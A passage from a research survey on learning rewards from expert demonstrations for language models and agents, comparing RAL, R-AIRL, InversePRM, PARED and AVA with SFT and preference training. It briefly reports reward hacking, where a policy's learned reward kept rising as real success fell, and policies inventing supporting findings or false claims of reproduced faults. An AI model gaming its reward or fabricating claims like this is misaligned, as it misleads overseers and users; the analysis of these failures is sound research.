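| RAL, larger critic | 94.9% (4B) | 87.8% (32B) | 81.6% (32B) |

With a large enough critic, RAL matched the verifier on the first two tasks and beat it on the third, chemical formulas. Part of that advantage may come from the critic's graded scores. If all eight answers to a question are wrong, a verifier gives them all zero and the policy learns nothing, but the critic may still score the nearly correct ones higher. SFT did far better than both methods on chemical formulas and is also the cheapest, so the company should try it first even when it expects reasoning to help.

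The comparison favours RAL in several ways. Bou and colleagues trained it for longer than the verifier baselines and reported each method's best score on the evaluation set, which gives longer runs more chances to score well. They also put criteria in the critic's prompts, describing the reference as the exact product for multiplication and listing the rules for a valid solution for Countdown. The critic still had to learn to apply these criteria, but it didn't have to infer them from the reference answers alone. A support company could likewise put its standards in the critic's prompt, though it can't state the right fix for a new ticket.

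No experiment isolates why a single-answer critic worked for Bou and colleagues and not for Cai and colleagues. The models and tasks differ, and so do the rewards. RARO's single-answer version rewarded the policy according to a sampled verdict, so an answer with a 30% chance of passing as the expert's got either 1 or 0. RAL gives it 0.3. Damani and colleagues show another advantage of using the probability itself. The log-ratio reward common in adversarial imitation has no upper limit, while $D$ stays between 0 and 1. With an ideal critic, the policy's expected reward is

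$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\frac{p_E(y\mid x)}{p_E(y\mid x)+\pi(y\mid x)},$$

which reaches its maximum of one half when the policy matches the expert's distribution $p_E$.

Papers also disagree about how large the critic should be. Ye and colleagues found that a critic about twice the student's size gave slightly worse results than one of equal size, and they argue that the two networks need to be balanced. Bou and colleagues consistently did better with larger critics, but they also skipped critic updates when the critic's recent accuracy exceeded a threshold, usually 75%. That may have let them use a more capable critic without it rejecting everything the policy wrote. Their answers were also short and exact, so the critic had far fewer stylistic differences to use than it would with chat responses.

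Bou and colleagues first compared RAL with a fixed judge on open-ended text. They asked an 8-billion-parameter model for a research abstract without naming a field, and used 5,000 biomedical abstracts as references. The fixed judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, which was told the intended field and compared each output with a real abstract. After training with this judge, 125 of the model's 128 final outputs were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With RAL, which trains a critic alongside the policy, nearly all the outputs were biomedical and their variety recovered to about its original level. This is encouraging for a company with 5,000 replies, although matching a field is much easier than diagnosing a fault.

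Their largest experiment trained a 32-billion-parameter policy, with a 235-billion-parameter critic, to write abstracts for US medical research grants from the titles alone. They added a replay buffer and computed rewards from a slowly updated average of the critic's weights so that the rewards changed less abruptly. Biomedical researchers then saw a real and a generated abstract side by side, and mistook the generated one for the real one 55% of the time. The rate was 44% for the same model before training and 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of three commercial models, none of which had trained on the real abstracts. Five AI judges made the same mistake 35% of the time for the trained model and at most 4% of the time for every other model.

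These rates measure how closely the text resembles real abstracts, not whether the science is sound. As training went on, the policy began to cite preliminary findings in support of its hypotheses, as real applicants do. It was given only a title, so it must have invented them. A support bot trained the same way could learn to write that it had reproduced the fault a customer reported, because good support staff often write that. A critic given only the question and the reply couldn't detect that the claim was false.

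## Scoring reasoning steps and agent actions

RARO learns from experts' final answers and scores each of the policy's answers as a whole. If the support company has also had its staff write down how they reached each diagnosis, it can try to infer a process reward, which scores individual steps. A supervisor could use this reward to find where a bot's diagnosis went wrong. In training, it could in principle discourage a faulty step without discouraging the sound steps before it. The idea also applies to agents, which are models that act over many turns by running commands or questioning a customer, with each action treated as a step.

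### How R-AIRL labels reasoning

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced reasoning adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (R-AIRL). It trains a critic to tell good reasoning traces from bad ones and trains the policy on the critic's scores, alternating between the two. If every expert trace counted as good and every policy trace as bad, the critic could take the authorship shortcut. Fanconi and colleagues therefore sort the traces differently:

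- The positive traces are the expert's, plus any policy traces that reach the same final answer as the expert's trace for that question.
- The negative traces are policy traces that reach a different answer, plus corrupted copies of the expert's traces.

Both sides now contain text written by the policy and text in the expert's style. For arithmetic, the corruptions flip an operator, change a number, or swap the final answer with an earlier result. For multiple-choice questions, ChatGPT wrote a plausible argument for each wrong option.

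The critic is a language model whose output layer gives each token a probability $D$ of belonging to a positive trace, based on the question and the text so far. The token's reward is the familiar $\log D-\log(1-D)$. Three versions of the method differ in which tokens the critic trains on:

- The sparse version uses only the last token.
- The interval version uses every 15th token.
- The dense version uses all of them.

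In the sparse and interval versions, each token in between gets the reward of the next supervised token.

A token's training label comes from its whole trace, so the correct opening steps of a failed solution are labeled negative. The critic scores each token without access to later ones, so at best it estimates roughly how often traces that begin this way turn out positive. A dense score is therefore closer to a running forecast of success than to a grade for the current step, and a sudden drop in it suggests an error.

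### A trace scored by hand

Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 4 pens and sells 10 pens, and the question is how many pens remain. The policy multiplies correctly but subtracts incorrectly. The table treats each piece of the policy's solution as one token and uses invented values of $D$. The interval version supervises every second token.

| Token | $D$ | Dense reward | Interval reward | Sparse reward |
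|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 4 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.39 | −2.20 |
| = 48 | 0.8 | 1.39 | 1.39 | −2.20 |
| 48 − 10 | 0.8 | 1.39 | −1.39 | −2.20 |
| = 28 | 0.2 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −2.20 |
| Answer: | 0.2 | −1.39 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| 28 | 0.1 | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Average | | −0.22 | −0.73 | −2.20 |

The dense rewards drop exactly where the error occurs. The interval rewards drop one token early, because "48 − 10" gets the same score as the wrong result that follows it. The sparse rewards don't show where the error is.

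For the GRPO update, R-AIRL averages the rewards over each trace, standardises the averages within a group of eight traces, and gives every token in a trace the same advantage. If the group contained only this trace and a better one, their advantages would be −1 and +1 in all three versions. The −1 would apply equally to "12 × 4 = 48" and "= 28", so training would make both less likely. R-AIRL's dense rewards can locate an error, but its policy update does not use that information.

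Averaging can also hide a late error. An incorrect 20-token trace that scores 1.39 on each of its first 18 tokens and −2.20 on each of the last two has a dense average of 1.03. A correct trace to which the critic gives $D=0.7$ throughout averages only 0.85, so it ranks below the incorrect one. With sparse rewards, the correct trace would rank higher, scoring 0.85 against −2.20.

### Accuracy after training

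Fanconi and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models on GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects), and MedReason (medical exam questions). People wrote the GSM8K demonstrations, and language models wrote the others. The table gives the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly. The last column shows results for RL with a reward for the correct final answer.

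| Task and model | SFT | Sparse | Interval | Dense | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
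| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| MedReason, Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

R-AIRL beats SFT in seven of the nine settings when the best version is chosen for each row. The sparse version alone also wins seven, so the count doesn't depend on choosing versions after seeing the results, which usually inflates a method's performance. The size of the wins is a bigger concern, because the four wins outside GSM8K are between 1.7 and 2.5 points and the 95% confidence interval for each score extends about two points either way. Both losses are with Llama, by 3.9 points on MMLU-Pro and 1.9 on MedReason.

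The published results tables don't include the models' GSM8K scores before any of this training, which are needed to interpret the large gains. SFT on people's short worked solutions can harm a model that already reasons well. If that happened here, part of R-AIRL's advantage over SFT comes from avoiding that harm.

The results also don't support denser rewards as a training signal. The sparse version, which gives one score for the whole trace, did best in most settings, and the dense version did worse than SFT in five. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the critic's errors on individual tokens, which make the policy's reward noisier. The averaging problem described above may also contribute. In some runs the learned reward rose while accuracy didn't, so anyone monitoring only the reward would have missed the failure.

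They had also tried to stabilise training by warming up the critic for 250 steps, updating it three times for each policy update, and training it partly on traces from the last 50 batches. They limited the size of token rewards too, but saw no clear benefit when they tested six limits.

### Choosing among traces

The critic can also rank several solutions at inference time. Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 traces per question and kept the one with the highest average reward, giving more weight to later tokens. This beat choosing a trace at random in 26 of 27 cases. The largest gain, 17.4 points, came from the failed dense run on GSM8K, where ranking raised accuracy from 38.4% to 55.7%, still well below SFT without ranking. The sparse version of the same model gained 3.0 points.

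Random choice is a weak baseline. A better one is majority voting, which picks the final answer that most traces reach and needs no reward model. The next table shows the improvement in percentage points for the Qwen2.5-7B model after SFT, which got 70.1% on GSM8K with one trace. The last column is for votes weighted by the sparse reward.

| Traces sampled | Highest log-probability | Majority vote | Highest sparse reward | Weighted vote |
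|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 7.5 | 8.1 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 10.9 | 9.9 | 12.3 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 15.6 | 11.3 | 16.4 |

The reward is most useful when the company can generate only two or three drafts. With 16 drafts, voting does better than the reward, and combining the two improves on voting alone by less than a point. Voting requires answers that a program can count as identical. Support replies aren't identical in this way, so voting would be a weaker alternative to the reward at the support desk. However, all these tests used answers that a program could count. Critics trained on one subject also helped rank solutions in another, with gains of up to 13.0 points, which is somewhat encouraging.

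### Locating an error

To test whether the rewards can locate mistakes, Fanconi and colleagues took correct solutions to GSM8K questions and changed one operator or number in each, without changing the final answer. They predicted that the error was at the largest drop in reward from one token to the next. The highest success rate was 86.1%, for Llama with interval rewards, when a prediction within seven tokens of the error counted as correct.

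Chance would have given 56.0% on that measure, since a 15-token interval covers a large part of a short solution. Dense rewards located the error to within one token in 65.8% of cases with Llama, compared with about 12% by chance. The figures for the other two models were 47.6% and 62.0%. Dense rewards were therefore much better for locating errors than for training.

The test errors were the same kinds of corruption that the critic had trained on. A critic that had learned to recognise altered numbers might do much worse at recognising a false assumption or a forgotten condition. For the policy's own mistakes, the evidence is individual examples in which the reward falls at the first wrong step. A company could run a better test by having staff mark the first error in a few hundred of its bot's failed diagnoses.

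### Does R-AIRL avoid a verifier?

Fanconi and colleagues say their method needs no external verifier. No outside program rewards the policy, but the critic's labels depend on whether the policy's answer matches the expert's. This means comparing two numbers on GSM8K, which is the same check a verifier makes, and comparing two options on multiple-choice questions.

The method depends heavily on this check. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and interval rewards on GSM8K, accuracy was 31% when the critic only separated expert traces from policy traces, and 56% when answer agreement determined the labels. Adding corrupted traces left accuracy at 56%, but ranking 16 traces then added 18 points instead of 8. Fanconi and colleagues also used correctness on validation questions to choose which checkpoint of each model to test.

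Anyone who can run R-AIRL as tested could therefore give the policy a reward of one for matching the expert's answer and zero otherwise. This is simpler and worked better in all nine settings, as the verifier column shows. The reason to train the critic is that it can later score traces on questions with no known answer.

The support company would have trouble labelling the traces, because two replies that recommend the same fix are rarely worded the same way. It could ask staff or another model whether two fixes agree, which would amount to an imperfect verifier. Without a verifier, the 31% result is the closest guide to what the company should expect.

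Other work on process rewards for reasoning also relies on knowing which answers are right. In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) infer a token-level reward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions to 7,000 mathematics and 7,000 coding problems, with four solutions per problem. They derive their method from maximum-entropy IRL, using the same importance weights that Shi and colleagues used for text generators. The derivation requires only expert traces, but training with only those traces was unstable. They therefore kept only the policy's failed attempts as negatives, added corrected attempts to the expert data, and trained the policy mainly on whether its final answer was right. They gave the inferred reward 5% to 10% of the weight of that outcome.

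Even at this weight, it seems to have helped. The averages below are for Qwen3-4B-Base over five mathematics benchmarks and two coding benchmarks.

| | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| SFT on the expert's solutions | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| RL on the outcome alone | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| RL on the outcome and inferred reward | 41.6 | 39.8 |

SFT made the model worse here, which makes it more plausible that SFT was also a weak baseline for R-AIRL. Wu and colleagues found the inferred reward particularly useful on problems the model had always failed, where the reward, like RAL's critic, can still rank the failed attempts. Training a 3-billion-parameter model took 13.3 hours, compared with 9 hours using the outcome reward alone.

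*AIRL-S* (2025) also combines an adversarially learned process reward with an outcome reward. An equal mixture worked best, and either reward alone was weaker. According to Bou and colleagues, AIRL-S learns from reasoning traces already filtered for correctness. These results support using process rewards to supplement a verifier, but they don't show how well process rewards work without one.

### When the environment responds

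An agent writes an action and then receives an observation that it didn't write. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) formalises this for a task $x$, with action $a_t$ and observation $o_t$ at turn $t$:

$$a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,a_{<t},o_{<t}),\qquad o_t\sim\text{Env}(\cdot\mid x,a_{\le t},o_{<t}).$$

A customer's next message depends on what the bot told them, so errors can compound more than in a single reply. The bot can also repair some errors, for example by explaining how to restore a file it wrongly told the customer to delete. To learn such repairs, the bot has to practise in situations it has caused, and something has to score what it does there.

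This is a strong argument for practice, but it supports inferring the reward only in some conditions. A coding agent can run tests, which provide a reward without inference. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out that even then, one score at the end gives little guidance about which of several hundred actions mattered. The case for inference is strongest when the environment responds but doesn't report success, such as when customers stop writing.

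### InversePRM

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) proposed InversePRM, a method for learning a process reward from demonstrations of this kind. InversePRM treats each turn, including the agent's reasoning and the command that follows, as one action. Its process reward is a Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, which credits action $a$ in state $s$ for later rewards. This suits the support desk, where asking for a log file solves nothing immediately but may be the best action.

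The reward for a single action is the difference between successive Q-values:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that the current policy would take there. Choudhury trains the Q-function as a classifier, using the logistic function of this difference as the probability that a transition came from the expert. Suppose $Q$ is 2.0 for asking for the log file and 1.5 for the bot's likely next message. With $\gamma=0.9$, the implied reward is 0.65, and the classifier puts the probability of an expert transition at 0.66.

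Each iteration has three stages:

1. The agent attempts the tasks. Its transitions join those of all earlier policies as negative examples, and the expert's are positive.
2. The Q-function trains to separate the two sets, with $a'$ sampled afresh from the current policy.
3. The policy trains to choose actions with high Q-values, with a KL penalty towards the previous iteration's policy.

The penalty is measured against the previous policy, not the original one, because the Q-function was trained on the previous policy's behavior and may be inaccurate for very different behavior.

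Choudhury tested the method on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The agent types commands like "go to shelf 1" and can take at most 30 actions. The expert, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with feedback from GPT-4o, supplied 10,000 demonstrations. The learner was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. AgentPRM, a companion method in the same paper, uses no expert demonstrations in its RL stages. It estimates Q-values from the success or failure of 70,000 of the agent's own attempts. The table gives success rates on tasks unlike those in training.

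| | All tasks | Tasks with two objects |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 91.0% | 94.1% |
| SFT | 63.4% | 29.4% |
| Starting policy | 64.9% | 35.3% |
| InversePRM, first iteration | 82.8% | 35.3% |
| InversePRM, second iteration | 86.6% | 64.7% |
| AgentPRM, first iteration | 73.9% | 58.8% |
| AgentPRM, second iteration | 85.8% | 58.8% |
| AgentPRM, third iteration | 88.1% | 64.7% |

InversePRM's 23-point improvement over SFT is much larger than most of R-AIRL's, and it required neither success labels to train the reward nor a check on answers. This is the clearest evidence so far that an inferred process reward can replace an outcome reward in training. However, the agent still needed an environment to practise in, and Choudhury selected the best policy on validation tasks.

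He attributes the gain to learning how to recover from mistakes. That is plausible, but he doesn't measure recoveries, and the agent may also have learned to search better before making any mistake. He also tested drawing half of AgentPRM's training states from the expert's attempts, which raised its first-iteration success from 73.9% to 82%, almost the same as InversePRM's. When outcomes are available, starting practice from states an expert reached may therefore be a simpler way to use demonstrations than inferring a reward.

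Until the policy was good, ranking actions with the Q-function helped less than training on it. With the starting policy, choosing among several candidate actions at each turn raised success only from 64.9% to 69.0%. With the policy from the first iteration, choosing actions this way gave 88.0% success.

The experiments also include a case of reward hacking. When AgentPRM's Q-function was trained on 10,000 attempts instead of 70,000, the policy's success rate peaked at 82% and then fell to 70%, while its process reward kept rising. Training several reward models on different parts of the data didn't reveal the problem, because all their scores rose together. AgentPRM learns its reward from outcomes, but nothing in InversePRM's design prevents the same failure. A company without success labels could notice it only by having people read conversations.

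### Web, coding and tool-use agents in 2026

A limited search up to October 2026 found no test of InversePRM's approach on web browsing, coding or real tool use. Most related work gets its step scores in other ways. *PRO-CUA* (2026) uses a judge model to score each step taken by agents that operate a computer. On the same web-browsing states, training on these scores produced a better policy than training with fixed rules. A strict judge (average score about 0.5) and a lenient one (above 0.7) led to similar policies, probably because GRPO uses only score differences within a group. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) uses the known fix and its tests to select coding traces whose intermediate steps are worth imitating, then runs SFT on them.

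*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* scores each step using the probabilities that an RL-trained agent and its reference model assign to it, much as DPO's implicit reward does. In multi-agent systems, these scores located the failing step almost as accurately as a method trained for that purpose. They require no new reward model, but the agent must already have been trained with a reward.

*AgentBrew* (2026) comes closer to inference from behaviour alone. It starts with raw records of tool use and has a model write the instruction that each record fulfils. An action's credit is how much easier it makes that instruction to predict, measured by the drop in average loss per token. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.4 after a search, stays at 1.4 after a second search and falls to 0.6 after a booking, the three actions get credits of 0.6, 0 and 0.8. This method recovers a goal in words instead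 of a numerical reward. The credit reflects how much an action reveals about the goal, which isn't always how much it helped, so a precaution that prevents a problem may get very little credit.

Another difficulty is that few human demonstrators are expert at everything. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) infers a reward from several people or systems who are each good at a different part of a task. In its language-model experiment, each demonstrator knew only one of five arithmetic tools and wrote "unknown" wherever the task needed another. Support staff who specialise in different products also have partial expertise, but they seldom mark what they don't know as clearly as these demonstrators did.

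## Testing demonstration-trained models against preference-trained ones

Most of the methods so far have been compared with SFT or with a verifier. The support company could instead pay people to compare replies and train its bot on their preferences. To find out which kind of data produces the better bot, it would have to train a bot on each, but the comparison can mislead in several ways.

### A fair test

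Each control in the table rules out a particular mistake.

| Control | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Same starting model | Crediting the data for abilities that one model already had |
| Same prompts | Crediting the method for having practised on more relevant questions |
| Same compute, including sampling | Crediting the reward for the benefit of extra drafts or longer training |
| Equal annotation cost | Treating 1,000 expert replies and 1,000 quick comparisons as the same investment |
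| An evaluator not used in training | Favouring a policy that has learned the evaluator's quirks |
| Temperature sweep | Mistaking a more cautious model for a better one |
| Repeated seeds | Mistaking a lucky run for a real effect |
| Prompts unlike the training data | Missing a reward that works only on familiar questions |

Several earlier experiments lacked one of these. For example, the evaluator of Li, Li and colleagues' RFT policy had also selected the policy's demonstrations. The evaluator should play no part in selecting demonstrations or checkpoints.

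Researchers often report a confidence interval over test prompts instead of repeating the training run. A win rate of 60% on 400 prompts has an interval of about five points either way. This interval reflects only the random choice of test prompts, so a second training run with a different seed could still score 52%.

### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose an expert demonstration costs \$8 (12 minutes at \$40 an hour) and a preference pair costs \$2 (three minutes). A budget of \$8,000 then buys 1,000 demonstrations, 4,000 preference pairs, or 250 demonstrations and 3,000 pairs. A test with 1,000 of each would spend \$8,000 on demonstrations but only \$2,000 on preference pairs.

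The published prices are much closer together. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, cite estimates of \$0.50 to \$1.00 for a human-written demonstration and \$0.67 for a human preference label. At \$0.75 per demonstration, \$8,000 buys about 10,700 demonstrations or 11,900 preference labels. With GPT-4o as the annotator, they paid \$0.0023 per demonstration and \$0.0011 per label. Sun and van der Schaar list high labelling costs among the drawbacks of preference data, but none of these figures shows that a label clearly costs more than a demonstration.

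Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters more than 1,000 times, on budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples. The tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. Below 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With larger budgets, models usually did better when most of the budget went to preference pairs, after some SFT. On three of the four tasks, models trained on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as models trained on 20,000, three-quarters of them demonstrations.

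Spending the whole budget on preference pairs worked badly, especially in mathematics, because DPO couldn't easily teach a pretrained model to write out its steps. Spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT before DPO improved results on analytical benchmarks by 15 to 20%. The advice to favour pairs held under most of the price ratios tested.

They tested no method that infers a reward from demonstrations, but their results make SFT followed by DPO, at the same total cost, the baseline such a method should beat. The support company has already paid for its 5,000 replies, so it should instead compare IRL on those replies with SFT on the same replies followed by DPO on as many preference pairs as it is willing to buy.

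### One reward from both kinds of data

The usual RLHF pipeline keeps the two kinds of data apart, so its reward model never learns from the demonstrations. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback*, argue that this wastes data and leaves the reward model poorly matched to the text the policy writes. They fit one reward to both kinds of data. In simplified form, the objective is

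$$w\,\mathcal L_{\text{demo}}(\phi)+\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}(\phi),$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{demo}}$ is the likelihood of the demonstrations under the reward's optimal policy, $\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood of the pairs, and $w$ sets their relative weight.

Suppose the reward has one feature, whether a reply names the software version, and the reference model names it in 30% of its replies. The staff name it in 60% of theirs, which with $\beta=1$ gives the feature a weight of 1.25, as in the earlier example. Given pairs that differ only in this feature, annotators prefer the reply that names the version 65% of the time, which gives a weight of 0.62. With $w=1$ and equal numbers of demonstrations and pairs, the joint fit gives a weight of 0.96. The resulting policy names the version in 53% of replies, compared with 60% from the demonstrations alone and 44%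 from the pairs alone. This compromise is sensible if the two sources differ by chance, but if they differ because the annotators don't know why the version matters, the company would do better to trust its staff.

Li, Zeng and colleagues compared joint learning with RLHF, DPO and SPIN, and ran three trials with their Pythia models. They report that joint learning did better than the existing methods, particularly when good preference data was scarce. SPIN uses only demonstrations, while joint learning also uses preferences, so SPIN's worse result doesn't show that demonstrations are less worth collecting. RLHF is a fairer comparison because it uses both kinds of data, one after the other. The run with a 7-billion-parameter model used online DPO instead of PPO, so it doesn't test the same optimiser as the smaller runs.

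### A distribution over rewards

Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, learn a distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. Their method, AVA (approximated variational alignment), has one version for demonstrations and another for preference pairs. The network has two outputs at each position. One is a Q-value for every possible next token, from which the policy's probabilities follow. The other is the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian distribution $q_t$ for the token's reward. On demonstrations, training maximises

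$$\sum_t\Big[\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_t\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,1)\big)+\lambda\log q_t(\delta_t)\Big],\qquad \delta_t=Q_t-\gamma Q_{t+1},$$

where $Q_t$ is the Q-value of the token the expert wrote. The likelihood term is SFT. The KL term keeps the rewards close to a standard Gaussian, and the last term makes the temporal difference $\delta_t$ a plausible reward. If $q_t$ never moved from the standard Gaussian, the last term would be $-\lambda\delta_t^2/2$ plus a constant, which is almost the squared penalty that Wulfmeier and colleagues use.

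The most relevant experiment trained small reward models on three sets of human preferences. The demonstration-trained models were given only the preferred reply from each pair. The table shows how often each model ranked the preferred reply higher.

| | Harmless, GPT-2 | Harmless, BART | Helpful, GPT-2 | Helpful, BART | Summary, GPT-2 | Summary, BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, pairs | 70.0% | 69.0% | 69.4% | 67.6% | 59.3% | 59.3% |
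| AVA, pairs | 70.3% | 72.3% | 72.4% | 74.8% | 61.8% | 64.3% |
| AVA, demonstrations | 70.5% | 70.4% | 69.8% | 69.2% | 62.1% | 59.0% |

The demonstration version beat the standard preference model in five of the six columns, by 0.4 to 2.8 points, although it never saw a rejected reply. The figures need checking before they can count as strong evidence for demonstrations. In five columns they match, to two decimal places, those of a stripped-down preference version that did train on the contrast between preferred and rejected replies. Two different objectives are very unlikely to produce scores this close. In the checklist attached to the 2024 preprint, the researchers also answer "no" to the questions about measures of variation and significance tests.

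Cai, Yuan and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B-chat directly. With demonstrations, AVA beat SFT by 58.1% to 34.7% on general instructions and by 47.0% to 43.3% on mathematics, and the remaining comparisons were ties. With preference pairs, AVA and DPO tied on over 70% of the harmless and helpful prompts, and AVA's win rate was about one percentage point higher than DPO's on each of the three tasks. The two experiments used different datasets, so neither compared a policy trained on demonstrations with one trained on human preferences. The main text does not name a judge and refers readers to an appendix for how win rates were calculated.

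### A reward built from eight features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. Its method, PARED, reduces each response to eight numbers that measure its helpfulness, harmlessness, length and mixture of topics. A logistic critic uses these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products (44 terms in all) to distinguish expert responses from the policy's. The reward is $\log D$, where $D$ is the critic's estimate of the probability that a response came from the expert. PARED retrains the critic on fresh samples as the policy changes. Developers can see from the critic's weights which features the reward favours.

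GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained model's responses with the original model's, with each pair presented in both orders. The figures are win rates without ties.

| Training method | From the original model | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | |
| DPO, expert over policy | 46.9% | 82.0% |
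| RL on the average of the two scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| RL on the inferred reward | 72.1% | 85.8% |

The two RL rows separate the effects of on-policy training and reward inference better than any other result here, because both policies were trained on their own text. Starting from the original model, the inferred reward gave no gain over the plain scores, and SFT beat both. Starting from the SFT model, the inferred reward added 12 points, while the plain scores made the model worse. The critic may have learned how much helpfulness, harmlessness and length the experts chose, while the plain scores pushed the policy to maximise helpfulness and harmlessness. However, the inferred reward also took length and topics as inputs and kept adapting, so the comparison doesn't show that inference alone made the difference.

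PARED's lead over DPO is less certain. The 95% intervals overlap, at 83.0 to 88.2% for PARED and 78.9 to 84.7% for DPO, and they reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. The DPO pairs were also not human preferences, since each pair consisted of an expert response and one from the policy. Preference information may still have entered the PARED reward, because Gemma 3 27B supplied the helpfulness and harmlessness scores and developers usually train such models on preferences. Gemma and the Gemini judge both come from Google and may share some biases.

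With only 500 demonstrations, SFT won 57.9% of the time, and SFT followed by PARED won 65.5%. Among 16 drafts from another model, the one with the highest reward beat a random draft in 58.2% of decided cases. The critic had been much better at distinguishing experts from policies, which again suggests that recognising an author is easier than ranking one author's drafts.

### The record so far

The table gives one main comparison from each study, with the inferred reward's result before the baseline's. A dash means the comparison didn't measure that property. The last column covers preference training on human or AI labels.

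| Study | Model size | Baseline | Quality | Diversity | Robustness | Preference training compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wulfmeier and colleagues | T5 to 3B, Gecko | SFT | Translation BLEU up to 35.7 v 32.3 | Higher | No decline on small datasets | No |
| Cundy and Ermon | 7B | SFT | MAUVE 0.91 v 0.85 | Partly covered by MAUVE | Deleted planted errors | No |
| Yu, Li and Zhang | 0.5B | SFT | ROUGE-L 27.8 v 24.7 | – | – | No |
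| *InverseRLignment* | GPT-2, 2B | SFT, one draft | Helpful: 93.2% v 2.9% preferred | – | – | Not in this test |
| Li, Li and colleagues | 1.4B | SFT | Six-test average 37.7 v 37.3 | – | – | No |
| Chen, Deng and colleagues (SPIN) | 7B | SFT | Six-test average 61.0 v 59.5 | – | Collapsed in one later study | Yes, DPO on GPT-4 labels |
| Zeng, Liu and colleagues | 1B | SFT | 33% v 24% against demonstrator | – | Safety ranking fell to chance at 7B | No |
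| Shaikh and colleagues | 7B | SFT | User study 68.8% v 55.5% | – | Lost some coding ability | Not in this test |
| Hao and colleagues | T5-Base | SFT | BLEU-2 11.0 v 9.0 | – | – | No |
| Li, Xu and colleagues | 7B | Trained reward model | RM-Bench 70.2% v 70.1% | – | – | Reward models only |
| Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues | 7B | SFT | New events 89% v 80% | Lead held up to 128 attempts | Less forgetting | No |
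| Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov | 7B | SFT | DeepMath 57.5% v 42.3% | – | – | No |
| Ye, Dong and colleagues | 14B | SFT | GPT-4o score 52.1 v 50.6 | – | – | No |
| Bou and colleagues | 0.6B to 32B | SFT | Multiplication 86.1% v 0.5%, formulas 77.3% v 94.5% | About the original level | – | No |
| Fanconi and colleagues | 4B to 8B | SFT | Ahead in seven of nine settings | – | Critic helped on other subjects | No |
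| Wu, Zhu and colleagues | 4B | RL on outcomes | Mathematics 41.6 v 38.4 | – | – | No |
| Choudhury | 3B | SFT | Household tasks 86.6% v 63.4% | – | Tasks unlike training | No |
| Li, Zeng and colleagues | Up to 7B | RLHF, DPO, SPIN | Joint learning ahead | – | – | Yes |
| Cai, Yuan and colleagues | 7B | SFT | Instructions 58.1% v 34.7% | – | – | Reward models only |
| Wiliński and colleagues | 3B | SFT | 85.8% v 79.0% | – | Gain repeated on Gemma 3 4B | No |

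Training on inferred rewards usually produces higher-quality outputs than SFT, but the margin depends heavily on the task. It did worse than SFT on chemical formulas, in two of R-AIRL's settings, and when PARED started from the original model. Diversity results are favourable but exist for only a few methods, and none compares an IRL policy with a preference-trained one. Robustness is the least settled outcome, because each study that tested it measured something different.

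Few of the studies compare whole policies trained on the two kinds of data. Chen, Deng and colleagues report that SPIN outperformed DPO trained with extra preference labels from GPT-4. This result favours demonstrations, though SPIN collapsed in a later study. Joint learning from demonstrations and preferences did better than SPIN, which supports using both. Neither comparison was designed to equalise annotation cost.

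The models are also small by 2026 standards, and only one policy has more than 14 billion parameters. Wulfmeier and colleagues' work came from a frontier laboratory, but it reports research runs, not the training of a released product.

### On-policy training or the inferred reward

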